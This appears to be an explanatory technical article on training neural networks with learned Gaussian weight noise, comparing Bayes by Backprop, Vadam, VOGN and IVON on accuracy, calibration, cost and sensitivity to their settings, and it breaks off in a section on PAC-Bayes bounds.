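# Learned Gaussian Noise on Neural Network Weights: When It Improves Generalisation and Uncertainty Estimates, and When It Does Not

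## Training a distribution over weights instead of a single set

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a list of probabilities for what the photograph shows. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic that depend on many adjustable values, called weights. Ordinary training looks for one good value for each weight. Variational learning with Gaussian weight noise instead learns a mean and a variance for each weight. At every training step, it adds random noise to the mean, with the size of the noise set by the variance, and then adjusts both numbers. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes an unknown quantity by how plausible each possible value is.

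### Ordinary training

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on one example. For classification, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The average loss over all N training examples is a function of the weight vector w. The training algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short step the opposite way. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, repeats this with one step size for all weights. Adam, the other standard optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to give each weight its own step size.

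Batch normalisation and dropout are two common additions that matter for the experiments. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's intermediate outputs using their mean and variance over the current batch, which makes deep networks easier to train. Dropout sets a random subset of those outputs to zero at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them.

Most practitioners also use weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) gives a statistical interpretation of both the loss and weight decay. Minimising the loss alone finds the weights that make the training labels most probable. Adding weight decay amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Statisticians call such an assumption a prior.

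Standard training produces a single weight vector. Many other vectors may fit the training data about as well but make different predictions for a new photograph, and a single vector doesn't represent that disagreement. Bayes' rule combines a prior over the weights with the data to give a posterior distribution. Predictions are then averaged over all possible weight vectors in proportion to their plausibility under the posterior, which Blundell and colleagues compare to using an ensemble of infinitely many networks. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for networks of practical size, so variational methods choose a simple family of distributions and search for the member closest to the true posterior.

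### Drawing a noisy weight

The usual family is the diagonal Gaussian, also known as mean-field: each weight has its own mean m and standard deviation σ, and the noise on one weight is independent of the noise on every other. The learned distribution goes by the letter q. To draw a weight from it, the program draws a standard normal number ε (mean zero, variance one) and computes

w = m + σ × ε

Suppose a weight has mean m = 0.80 and standard deviation σ = 0.10. If ε is −1.5, the network uses w = 0.65 for this step; if the next draw is 0.4, it uses 0.84. Drawing one ε for every weight gives a slightly perturbed copy of the network at the means. Once ε is fixed, w is an ordinary function of m and σ, so standard backpropagation can compute gradients for both. This requires storing two numbers per weight instead of one.

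### The variational objective

If training minimised the loss of these noisy copies and nothing else, the easiest improvement would usually be to shrink every σ to zero, which leads straight back to a single weight vector. The variational objective prevents this with a penalty. In the form that Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, use, it reads

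L(q) = λ × E_q[average loss] + KL(q ‖ p)

Here E_q[average loss] is the expected training loss of a network drawn from q, p is the prior, and λ is a positive number that sets the balance between the loss and the penalty. Blundell and colleagues call the loss term the likelihood cost and the penalty the complexity cost.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. To compute it, draw weights from q, take the logarithm of q's density minus the logarithm of p's density at each draw, and average. The result is zero when q and p coincide and positive otherwise. (It is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping q and p generally changes the answer.) For a single weight with a Gaussian prior of mean zero and standard deviation s, there is an exact formula:

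KL = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + m²)/(2s²) − ½

With s = 1, a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a penalty of 0. Narrowing σ to 0.1 raises the penalty to 1.81, and narrowing it to 0.01 raises it to 4.11. Moving the mean to 2 while keeping σ at 1 gives a penalty of 2. The objective therefore penalises precision as well as distance from zero, so training narrows a weight's distribution only where the added precision lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty.

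A one-weight example shows how λ settles the bargain. Near its minimum, a smooth loss looks like a parabola with some curvature h, the second derivative. Noise of standard deviation σ then adds ½hσ² to the expected loss. Multiply that by λ, add the penalty, set the derivative with respect to σ to zero, and the best noise level comes out as

σ² = 1 / (λh + 1/s²)

With h = 0.01 and s = 1, the best σ is about 0.045 when λ = 50,000 and about 0.41 when λ = 500, roughly nine times as much noise. A larger λ therefore means less noise. Higher curvature also reduces the noise. If a weight's exact value hardly affects the loss, its σ stays close to the width of the prior, but if small changes to the weight raise the loss sharply, its σ becomes very small.

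The natural setting for λ is N, the number of training examples, which is why λ is also called the effective sample size. If the loss is a negative log-probability and λ = N, then L(q) differs from the divergence between q and the true posterior only by a constant. Minimising L(q) therefore also minimises this divergence, which cannot be computed directly. Shen and colleagues treat N as a starting point. They warn that too small a λ can make the noise large and training unstable, and that too large a λ may give a "collapsed posterior that offers little benefits", in effect an ordinary network. Values above N also make q narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes, which researchers call a cold posterior.

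### Mean prediction and averaged prediction

After training, there are two ways to make predictions with q. The mean prediction runs the network once, with each weight set to its mean. The averaged prediction draws S sets of weights from q, runs the network on the same input with each set, and averages the resulting probabilities, so it needs S passes. Shen and colleagues use S = 64. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) also uses 64 and reports no significant gain from larger values.

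The prediction made with the mean weights can differ a lot from the average prediction of sampled networks, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, suppose a blurred photograph shows either a dog or a cat. The network with the mean weights gives "dog" a probability of 0.95, while three sampled networks give it 0.97, 0.90 and 0.38, which average to 0.75. Both predictions are "dog", so accuracy is unchanged, but the averaged prediction is much less confident. If three in four photographs like this one show dogs, 0.75 is the correct probability and the network with the mean weights is overconfident.

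Averaging helped here because the sampled networks disagreed. If they had given 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, averaging would have left the confidence at 0.95, whether or not that was justified. When the mean network is already well calibrated or underconfident, averaging can lower confidence too far. The benefit of the noise at test time depends on whether it makes the sampled networks disagree on inputs the mean network is likely to get wrong.

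Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo (MC) dropout also average predictions, which makes them the natural alternatives. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, typically about five, each trained independently from different random starting weights. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls ensembles "a very strong baseline", though one that multiplies the computation needed for training. MC dropout leaves dropout switched on at test time and averages several predictions from the same network.

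### Measuring the quality of predictions

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the most probable class is correct. In the dog example, it is the same whether that class has a probability of 0.95 or 0.75. Three other measures also depend on this probability.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. If the blurred animal is a cat, the mean prediction, which gave cat a probability of 0.05, scores 3.00, while the averaged prediction, which gave it 0.25, scores 1.39. If the animal is a dog, the averaged prediction scores worse, at 0.29 against 0.05 for the mean prediction. Over many such photographs, three-quarters of them dogs, the mean prediction averages 0.79 and the averaged prediction 0.56.

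The NLL of the averaged prediction is never worse than the average NLL of the individual sampled networks, because the negative logarithm is convex. This does not guarantee that the averaged prediction beats that of the network at the mean weights, since the sampled networks are noisy copies of that network and may each be worse than it. Whether averaging helps has to be tested empirically.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), summed over the classes and averaged over the inputs. Lower is again better. Valdenegro-Toro divides the sum by the number of classes, while the figures in Shen and colleagues are consistent with the undivided sum. On a ten-class task, the same predictions can therefore score 0.09 with the division and 0.9 without it.

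Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Because confidence varies from input to input, the calculation sorts predictions into bins by the probability of the top class. ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

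Here is the calculation for ten predictions and two bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28, which is poor. If all ten predictions go into a single bin instead, average confidence is 0.70, seven of the ten are correct, and the ECE is exactly zero. The network was underconfident in one range and overconfident in the other, and these errors cancel in the single bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that binning can conceal opposite errors in general, and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) adds that the measured value is biased and depends strongly on the number of bins. Wieczorek and colleagues use 15 bins. Small differences in ECE between papers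 with different binning therefore mean little.

A worse problem is that a useless network can have an excellent ECE. Shen and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using twelve different starting values for the curvature estimate that sets the initial noise. With the smallest value, and hence the most noise, training failed, and accuracy was 9.9%, no better than guessing. Yet this network had the lowest ECE of the twelve, 0.0033, while the most accurate network, at 92.7%, had an ECE of 0.0066. The failed network's NLL was 2.303, the natural logarithm of ten, and its Brier score was 0.900. These are the values for a network that gives every class a probability of one-tenth whatever the picture. Such a network is perfectly calibrated if it is right a tenth of the time, because its confidence is always one-tenth.

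NLL and the Brier score do not have this weakness. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. ECE is weak evidence on its own but useful alongside NLL, the Brier score and accuracy.

Accuracy can also improve while NLL gets worse during ordinary training. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of the collection with a hundred classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse. The network picked the right class more often, but it also became overconfident.

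### The two claims

Supporters of learned weight noise make two claims, both of which appear in Blundell and colleagues' 2015 paper. The first is that training with noise finds better weights, because a network trained under constant noise should settle on weights that do not depend on fine detail in the training data, and so should do better on new data. The fair test is to compare predictions made with the mean weights against those of a network trained normally with SGD or Adam, since neither uses noise at test time.

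The other claim is that training a distribution over weights gives better probabilities, because averaging predictions over noisy copies of the network lowers confidence where the copies disagree. Testing this requires comparing the averaged prediction with the prediction from the mean weights of the same training run. Published results often compare the averaged prediction with that of an ordinary network instead, which shows whether the whole method works but doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of training with noise.

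Overconfidence can also be corrected with much less computation, which makes the claim about probabilities harder to establish. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides a finished network's raw output scores by one number fitted on held-out data, was often the most effective of the corrections they compared. It leaves the network's choice of class unchanged and needs only one pass per prediction. To justify sixty-four passes, learned weight noise has to provide a benefit that temperature scaling cannot.

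## How the size of the noise is learned during training

Learning the means of the weights works much like ordinary training, except that it uses the gradient at a noisy copy of the network. The standard deviations are harder to learn because the best noise level for a weight depends on the curvature of the loss, which is a second derivative, and standard backpropagation computes only first derivatives. The methods that appeared between 2011 and 2024 differ mainly in how they estimate this curvature and in how much time, memory and tuning the estimate requires.

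### Squared gradients and Bayes by Backprop

Early variational methods needed an exact formula for the expected loss, which existed only for very simple networks. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) instead estimated the expected loss by sampling, which works for almost any network that backpropagation can train. Graves used a known result for Gaussians, that the derivative of the expected loss with respect to a weight's mean equals the average first derivative of the loss with respect to that weight over noisy draws of the weights. He also used the related result that the derivative with respect to the weight's variance σ² is half the average second derivative.

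Second derivatives are expensive, so Graves replaced them with squared first derivatives, computed separately for each training example. The replacement is exact only if the network's predicted probabilities match the data. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation s, the best noise level then satisfies

1/σ² = 1/s² + (sum over the training examples of the squared gradient)

with the squared gradients averaged over noisy draws. This is the one-weight formula σ² = 1/(λh + 1/s²) with squared gradients standing in for curvature. Weights with large gradients get little noise.

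Graves tested the method on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences, with a network of 139,536 weights that transcribes speech into phonemes (the basic sounds of a language). The error rate was 23.8% with learned noise, 25.4% with noise of one fixed size and 27.1% with ordinary training. The fairest comparison is with a fourth network, which had fixed noise and a learned Gaussian prior and reached 24.7%, because it and the learned-noise network both trained on all 3,696 utterances. For the other two, 184 utterances were held out to decide when to stop training. Learning the size of the noise therefore accounts for about 0.9 points, though Graves reported only one figure per network, on a test set of 192 utterances. Training with learned noise took 384 passes through the data, against 44 for ordinary training. Graves recommended switching the noise off at test time, so this result is relevant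 to the claim about better weights but not to the one about averaging.

The learned noise also helped show which weights mattered. Graves deleted the weights whose means were small compared with their standard deviations. Removing 78% of the weights this way raised the error only to 24.0%, and retraining the rest lowered it to 23.3%.

Squared gradients make the derivative for σ² biased: even averaged over many draws, it differs from the true derivative wherever squared gradients differ from curvature. Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues published in 2015, removes the bias by differentiating through w = m + σε. Raising σ slightly moves w by ε times that amount, so the derivative of the loss with respect to σ is the ordinary gradient g multiplied by ε. To keep σ positive, the program stores another number ρ and computes σ = ln(1 + e^ρ). A standard deviation of 0.10, for example,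 corresponds to ρ ≈ −2.25. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw ε for every weight and compute w = m + σε.
2. Run backpropagation once at w to get g.
3. Update m using g plus the penalty's derivative.
4. Update ρ using g × ε × 1/(1 + e^−ρ) plus the penalty's derivative.

Blundell and colleagues estimated the penalty from the same draws, so their method also works with priors for which the penalty has no convenient formula. Their prior was a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero, with settings that stayed fixed during training. Results got worse when they tried to learn those settings too. They attributed this to the prior having few parameters, which lets it adapt within a few steps to the poor initial weights, after which the penalty discourages the weights from moving away from those values. Graves had found a similar problem in networks without noise, where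 a fully learned Gaussian prior became too narrow and raised the error rate to 35.1%.

### Reducing the randomness of the gradients

The product g × ε is correct on average, but any single value is mostly chance. Close to the mean, the gradient at the noisy weight is roughly g₀ + hσε, where g₀ is the gradient at the mean. Multiplying by ε gives g₀ε + hσε², which averages to hσ over many draws because ε has mean zero and ε² has mean one. If h = 0.01, σ = 0.045 and g₀ = 0.01, the useful signal is 0.00045, while the random part has a typical size of 0.01, about 22 times as large. Training would have to average over roughly 500 steps to shrink the error to the size of the signal.

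Averaging over a larger batch should help, but Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, showed why it helps less than expected. Programs usually draw one set of noisy weights for a whole batch, since a separate set for every example would be slow. All the examples then share the same accidents of the draw. If V is the variance of the loss estimate from one example and C is the covariance between two examples in the same batch, the variance of the average over B examples is

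V/B + C × (B − 1)/B

Only the term with V shrinks as the batch grows. With V = 1 and C = 0.05, the variance is 0.060 for a batch of 100 and 0.051 for a batch of 1,000, so ten times the computation removes only about a seventh of the variance.

The local reparameterisation trick adds the noise one stage later, to each unit's weighted sum of its inputs instead of to the weights. If the weights are independent Gaussians, the sum is Gaussian too, with mean Σaᵢmᵢ and variance Σaᵢ²σᵢ² for inputs aᵢ. The program can therefore draw each sum directly, with fresh noise for every example, without drawing the weights. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, that takes a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million. It also makes the gradient for σ less noisy, even for a batch of one, because the noise in each sum now comes from one random number instead of a thousand, which makes that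 number's effect easier to detect.

The trick is exact only for fully connected layers. Convolutional layers, which are standard in image networks, reuse the same weights at many positions in the image, so their sums are not independent. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that also works for convolutional and recurrent networks. Zero-centred Gaussian noise has the same distribution after a random change of sign, so the program draws one matrix of noise for the batch and randomly flips the signs of its rows and columns for each example. In practice it applies the flips to the layer's inputs and outputs, which takes two matrix multiplications instead of one, so each update needs about twice as much computation as with shared noise. In every network that Wen and colleagues measured, the variance of the gradient was inversely proportional to the batch size, as it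 would be with fully independent noise.

Both techniques make the gradient for σ more reliable, but σ must still be trained separately, with its own step size and storage. Adam normally stores three numbers per weight (the weight and two running averages). With Bayes by Backprop it stores six, because σ adds another three.

### Reading the noise from an Adam-like average

Khan, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam*, avoided the separate training of σ by using natural gradients. An ordinary gradient step measures distance in the stored numbers, whereas a natural-gradient step measures how much the distribution q changes. Moving a mean by 0.01 hardly alters a Gaussian with σ = 1, but it shifts one with σ = 0.001 by ten standard deviations. Taking this into account for independent Gaussian weights leads to three simple updates,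 where β is a step size and g is the gradient at a noisy draw:

h ← (1 − β)h + β × (curvature at the noisy weight)

m ← m − β(g + δm)/(h + δ)

σ = 1/√(N(h + δ))

The running average h now determines both the step size for each mean and the size of the noise. Khan and colleagues call this scheme variational online Newton, after Newton's method, which divides gradients by curvature. Adam already keeps a similar average, of squared gradients, so a variational method needs little more storage than Adam.

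The loss of a neural network curves downwards in some directions, so the measured curvature can be negative. If h + δ falls below zero, the variance is also negative and the scheme fails. Khan and colleagues proposed replacing the curvature with either of two quantities that are never negative.

Vadam uses the squared gradient of the whole batch, which Adam computes anyway. Its code differs from Adam's in only a few places: it computes the gradient at noisy weights, adds a term for the prior, and replaces the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero with one that depends on the prior. VOGN (variational online Gauss–Newton) instead squares each example's gradient and then averages the squares. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1, Vadam's squared batch gradient is zero, but VOGN's average of the squares is one.

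Khan and colleagues worked out the size of the discrepancy. For a batch of B examples out of N, the expected value of Vadam's estimate is

v × (mean of the squared per-example gradients) + (1 − v) × (full gradient)²

with v = (N − B)/(B(N − 1)). Near a minimum the full gradient is close to zero, which leaves only the part multiplied by v. With N = 50,000 and B = 50, v is 0.02. Vadam's h is then about fifty times smaller than VOGN's, and where h is much larger than δ its noise is about seven times wider. The two estimates agree on average for batches of one, but such small batches make training slow. In VOGN, the average of squares is itself only an approximation of curvature. It improves as a network fits its data better, but the error does not disappear here, because the method always evaluates gradients at perturbed weights.

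Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), made VOGN work on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes, where it came close to the accuracy of Adam and SGD. They compared it with Bayes by Backprop only on LeNet-5, a small network, because Bayes by Backprop converged very slowly on anything larger. Their version of VOGN needed several additions:

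- They started h at the average squared gradient of the first batch, so that the initial noise suited the network.
- They increased the weight of the penalty gradually during training, starting at about a tenth of its full value.
- They added a damping constant to h, which limits both the noise and the step size.
- When training used randomly cropped and mirrored photographs, they multiplied the effective sample size by ten on CIFAR-10 and by five on ImageNet.

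The larger sample size makes the noise up to about three times smaller on CIFAR-10. Osawa and colleagues justify the larger size by counting five crops and two orientations of each photograph as separate data, though they say the effect needs more theoretical study. Shen and colleagues object that damping departs from the Bayesian framework because it changes the noise for reasons unrelated to the prior or the data.

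VOGN is also slower than Adam, because it needs a gradient for each example and standard software returns one for the whole batch. On ImageNet, each pass through the data took 76 seconds with VOGN and 44 with Adam. Osawa and colleagues say that their implementation usually takes two to five times as long as Adam.

### IVON line by line

IVON, the optimiser that Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the updates of variational online Newton but estimates curvature from the batch gradient and the noise that the program has already drawn. It starts with the usual random weights as means, one initial value h₀ for every curvature, and λ normally equal to N. Each step then goes as follows:

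1. Draw noisy weights w = m + σε and compute the batch gradient g at w.
2. Estimate the curvature: ĥ = g × (w − m)/σ².
3. Update a running average of the gradient, G ← β₁G + (1 − β₁)g, and rescale it to correct for its start at zero.
4. Update the curvature average: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
5. Update the mean: m ← m − α(G + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate.
6. Set the noise: σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

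The estimate in line 2 uses the product of the noise and the gradient it produces. If the loss curves upwards, moving a weight up tends to raise its gradient and moving it down tends to lower it, so this product is positive on average. Since w − m = σε, the estimate equals g × ε/σ. Bayes by Backprop also uses the product g × ε, but IVON divides it by σ and uses the result to update a slowly changing average of curvature.

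For example, suppose a weight has m = 0.80 and σ = 0.10, and the loss is a parabola with curvature 0.5 and its minimum at 0.70. If ε = −1.5, then w = 0.65, the gradient is −0.025 and the curvature estimate is (−0.025) × (−0.15)/0.01 = 0.375. If ε = 0.4, the estimate is 0.28. If ε = −0.5, it is −0.125, which is negative even though the true curvature is positive everywhere. Only the average over many draws is close to 0.5. For other loss shapes, the average equals the curvature averaged over the noise.

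Negative estimates explain the last term in line 4. Write a for the old value of h + δ, and d for the change that an ordinary running average would make, (1 − β₂)(ĥ − h). The new value of h + δ is then

a + d + d²/(2a) = ((a + d)² + a²)/(2a)

which is positive for every d, because it is a sum of squares divided by a positive number. It also can't fall below half its old value in one step. Suppose β₂ = 0.999, h = 0.001 and δ = 0.0002, and one estimate comes out at −2. An ordinary average would take h + δ from 0.0012 to −0.0008, and the square root in line 6 would fail. The correction adds about 0.0017 and leaves 0.0009. Shen and colleagues took this correction from earlier work by Lin, Schmidt and Khan (2020), and it removes the need for VOGN's damping.

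The formula in line 6 is the earlier result for one weight in a different form. For a loss of ½h(w − c)² and a Gaussian prior of standard deviation s, the terms of the variational objective that depend on σ are

½λhσ² − ln σ + σ²/(2s²)

Setting their derivative to zero gives 1/σ² = λh + 1/s². IVON expresses the prior as weight decay, with δ = 1/(λs²), so the right-hand side becomes λ(h + δ) and

σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

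The derivative with respect to the mean is λ[h(m − c) + δm]. Line 5 drives the bracketed sum, the gradient plus weight decay, to zero.

For CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues used λ = 50,000 and δ = 0.0002. A weight with h = 0.5 then gets a standard deviation of 0.006, and one with h = 0.001 gets 0.13, about twenty times as much. A weight that has no effect on the loss has h = 0 and gets 0.32, the prior's standard deviation.

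Shen and colleagues compared the three ways of estimating curvature by training ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 272,000 weights, on CIFAR-10:

| Estimate of curvature | Used in | Accuracy | NLL | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the batch gradient | Vadam | 88.8% | 0.464 | 363 MB |
| Average of squared per-example gradients | VOGN | 92.4% | 0.226 | 645 MB |
| Gradient times noise | IVON | 92.6% | 0.219 | 363 MB |

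The weak result for the squared batch gradient is consistent with Khan and colleagues' analysis, since these networks were trained in batches of 50, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. IVON's estimate performs slightly better than VOGN's, but the gaps of 0.3 points in accuracy and 0.007 in NLL are only a little larger than the standard deviation between runs. IVON's main advantage is that it gets these results without per-example gradients.

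### Time and memory

Like Adam, IVON keeps three numbers per weight: the mean, the running gradient and h. It computes σ from h when needed. Shen and colleagues measured its cost against AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Besides ResNet-20, they trained two sizes of GPT-2, a language model design from 2019:

| Network | Cost | AdamW | VOGN | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
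| ResNet-20 | Hours | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| | Memory (GB) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-2, 125 million weights | Hours | 15.0 | – | 18.5 |
| | Memory (GB) | 21.8 | – | 23.2 |
| GPT-2, 355 million weights | Hours | 37.5 | – | 44.7 |
| | Memory (GB) | 23.7 | – | 27.7 |

On the image classifier, IVON takes the same time as AdamW, while VOGN takes nearly twice as long. On GPT-2, IVON is 23% slower than AdamW for the smaller model and 19% slower for the larger one, so Shen and colleagues' description of the computing requirements as "nearly identical" fits images better than language. Team Approx-Bayes' *Effective Variational Learning with IVON on GPT-2*, a blog post from the group that developed IVON, attributes the extra time to drawing noisy weights at every step. Shen and colleagues also say that their code was not fully optimised.

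These figures are for one noisy draw per step. Extra draws reduce the randomness of the gradient and somewhat improve accuracy and uncertainty estimates, but each needs its own forward and backward pass. The figures also leave out the search for good settings.

### Sensitivity to the settings

For image networks, Shen and colleagues recommend training IVON with the weight decay that works for SGD and a learning rate equal to SGD's or slightly higher. The settings with no counterpart in SGD are h₀ and λ, which together set the initial noise, and β₂, which controls how slowly h changes.

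They recommend a β₂ of about 0.99999 and warn that values such as 0.999 or 0.9999 can make training unstable. The instability comes from the randomness of the curvature estimate. For the weight considered earlier, with h = 0.01, σ = 0.045 and a gradient of 0.01 at the mean, a single estimate has a typical error of about 0.22, more than twenty times the true curvature. A running average with β₂ = 0.999 reduces the error to 0.005, which is still half the true curvature, and one with β₂ = 0.99999 reduces it to 0.0005.

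Shen and colleagues varied h₀ for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found that it had a large effect. The table below gives seven of their twelve values. The initial standard deviation for each h₀ follows from λ = 50,000 and δ = 0.0002.

| h₀ | Initial σ | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
| 0.002 | 0.095 | 44.0% | 1.492 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 | 0.102 |
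| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.242 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 92.6% | 0.233 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

At 0.001 the noise overwhelms the network, and the low ECE is misleading, as discussed earlier. At 0.002 the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is 31 points. From 0.1 to 5, accuracy changes by less than half a point, but ECE changes almost sixfold, so good calibration requires a narrower range of values than good accuracy does. At 5 the noisy copies are so similar that averaging them has little effect, and ECE is close to the 0.040 of a network trained with SGD.

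The starting value h₀ probably matters so much because h is a slow average, so the final noise is only partly learned and still depends on the h₀ that the researchers chose. Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs lasted 200 epochs (passes through the data) with batches of 50, which makes 200,000 steps. With β₂ = 0.99999, about 13.5% of h₀ remains in h at the end. Starting from h₀ = 0.5, that remainder is 0.068. A weight whose curvature estimates averaged exactly zero would therefore finish with a standard deviation of about 0.017, although 0.32 would be optimal under the variational objective. In the GPT-2 runs, which lasted 100,000 steps, 37% of the starting value remains.

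A good value of h₀ for one dataset does not carry over directly to another. Shen and colleagues used 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 0.05 for ImageNet, 0.001 for training GPT-2 from scratch and 1 for adapting existing language models to new tasks. Part of the difference comes from λ. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training photographs as CIFAR-10, so an h₀ ten times smaller still gives an initial standard deviation of 0.004, not far from the 0.006 on CIFAR-10. For GPT-2, they also capped the size of each update to stabilise training. On very small datasets, they found that setting λ above N improved performance and made short training runs more stable.

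IVON was much harder to tune in an independent test. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) used IVON to train a network of 83 weights to fit a curve through 200 noisy points, trying 160 combinations of learning rate, β₂ and δ. Only 26 combinations reached a training NLL below 1.0 after 500 epochs, all with δ of at least 0.1. With the best combination, training diverged on 14 of 20 newly generated datasets. On the other six, the median NLL outside the range of the training data was 2.11. The researchers' own method, which computes the weight distributions without gradient descent, never diverged and had a median of 0.79 over all 20 datasets.

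The experiment does not test IVON at its recommended settings, however. Herbrich and colleagues varied neither h₀ nor λ, and their largest β₂ was 0.9999, where Shen and colleagues had already reported occasional instability. They also used all 200 points in every step, so 500 epochs meant only 500 updates. With β₂ = 0.9999, about 95% of h₀ remains after that many updates, so h₀ largely determined the noise. The size of the dataset may explain why small values of δ failed. If λ was 200, a weight with no measured curvature gets a standard deviation of 7 when δ = 0.0001, in a network whose weights should be around 0.5. With δ = 0.1 it gets 0.22. Herbrich and colleagues also describe IVON as averaging squared gradients, but Vadam does that, not Shen and colleagues' algorithm. Their results are good evidence that IVON can fail badly on small datasets with unsuitable settings, but weak evidence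 about how it behaves on the large networks its developers tuned it for.

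## Why weight noise might improve generalisation: flat minima

The usual argument that weight noise finds better weights is based on the curvature of the loss. Noise steers training away from sharp minima, where the loss rises steeply on all sides, and towards flat minima, where it rises slowly. Flat minima should do better on new data because the test loss resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift matters less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. The link between noise and curvature follows from calculus, but the link between flatness and test accuracy is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed.

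### How noise penalises curvature

Suppose weight i has mean mᵢ, noise level σᵢ and gradient gᵢ, and let Hᵢⱼ stand for the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. For small noise, the loss at the noisy weights is approximately

loss(m) + Σᵢ gᵢσᵢεᵢ + ½ ΣᵢΣⱼ Hᵢⱼσᵢσⱼεᵢεⱼ

Averaging over the noise removes the gradient terms and the terms that mix two different weights, because each ε has mean zero and is independent of the others. What remains is the ½hσ² of the earlier one-weight example, summed over all weights, with hᵢ = Hᵢᵢ:

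E[loss(m + σε)] ≈ loss(m) + ½ Σ hᵢσᵢ²

On an exact parabola the curvature is the same everywhere, so this penalty is constant and the minimum does not move. Noise changes the solution only where curvature varies. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the loss (w² − 1)², which has minima at ±1 with curvature 8. With σ = 0.3, the minimum of the expected loss moves to about ±0.85. The original loss has a curvature of 4.8 there, but the training loss at the mean rises from 0 to 0.07.

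If every weight has the same fixed noise, the penalty is ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures, which mathematicians call the trace of the matrix H. Learned noise leads to a different penalty, because σ shrinks where curvature is high and the KL term charges for the shrinking. At the best noise level for one weight, σ² = 1/(λ(h + δ)), the added loss ½λhσ² and the KL term σ²/(2s²) sum to ½, which cancels the −½ in the KL formula. Of the terms that involve σ, only ln(s/σ) remains, and it equals ½ ln((h + δ)/δ). Adding up all the weights gives

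λ × loss(m) + ½λδ Σ mᵢ² + ½ Σ ln((hᵢ + δ)/δ)

This is the ordinary loss with weight decay, plus a logarithmic penalty on curvature. The table below shows how much the objective falls when the curvature of one weight halves, with λ = 50,000 and δ = 0.0002:

| Change in curvature | Fixed noise, σ = 0.01 | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 to 0.0005 | 0.00125 | 0.27 |

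Fixed noise penalises curvature almost entirely in the sharpest weights. With learned noise, halving a weight's curvature reduces the penalty by about the same amount for any weight whose curvature is well above δ. IVON probably falls between the two, since its noise still depends partly on the starting value h₀. Experiments with fixed noise are therefore only indirect evidence about learned noise.

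### What PAC-Bayes bounds guarantee

PAC-Bayes theory offers a more formal reason to expect good test performance. It gives upper limits on the test loss that hold with high probability over the random choice of training data. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from a standard result of this kind. With probability 95%, every distribution q satisfies

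expected test loss ≤ expected training loss + (1/λ) × [KL(q ‖ p) + ln 20 + Ψ]

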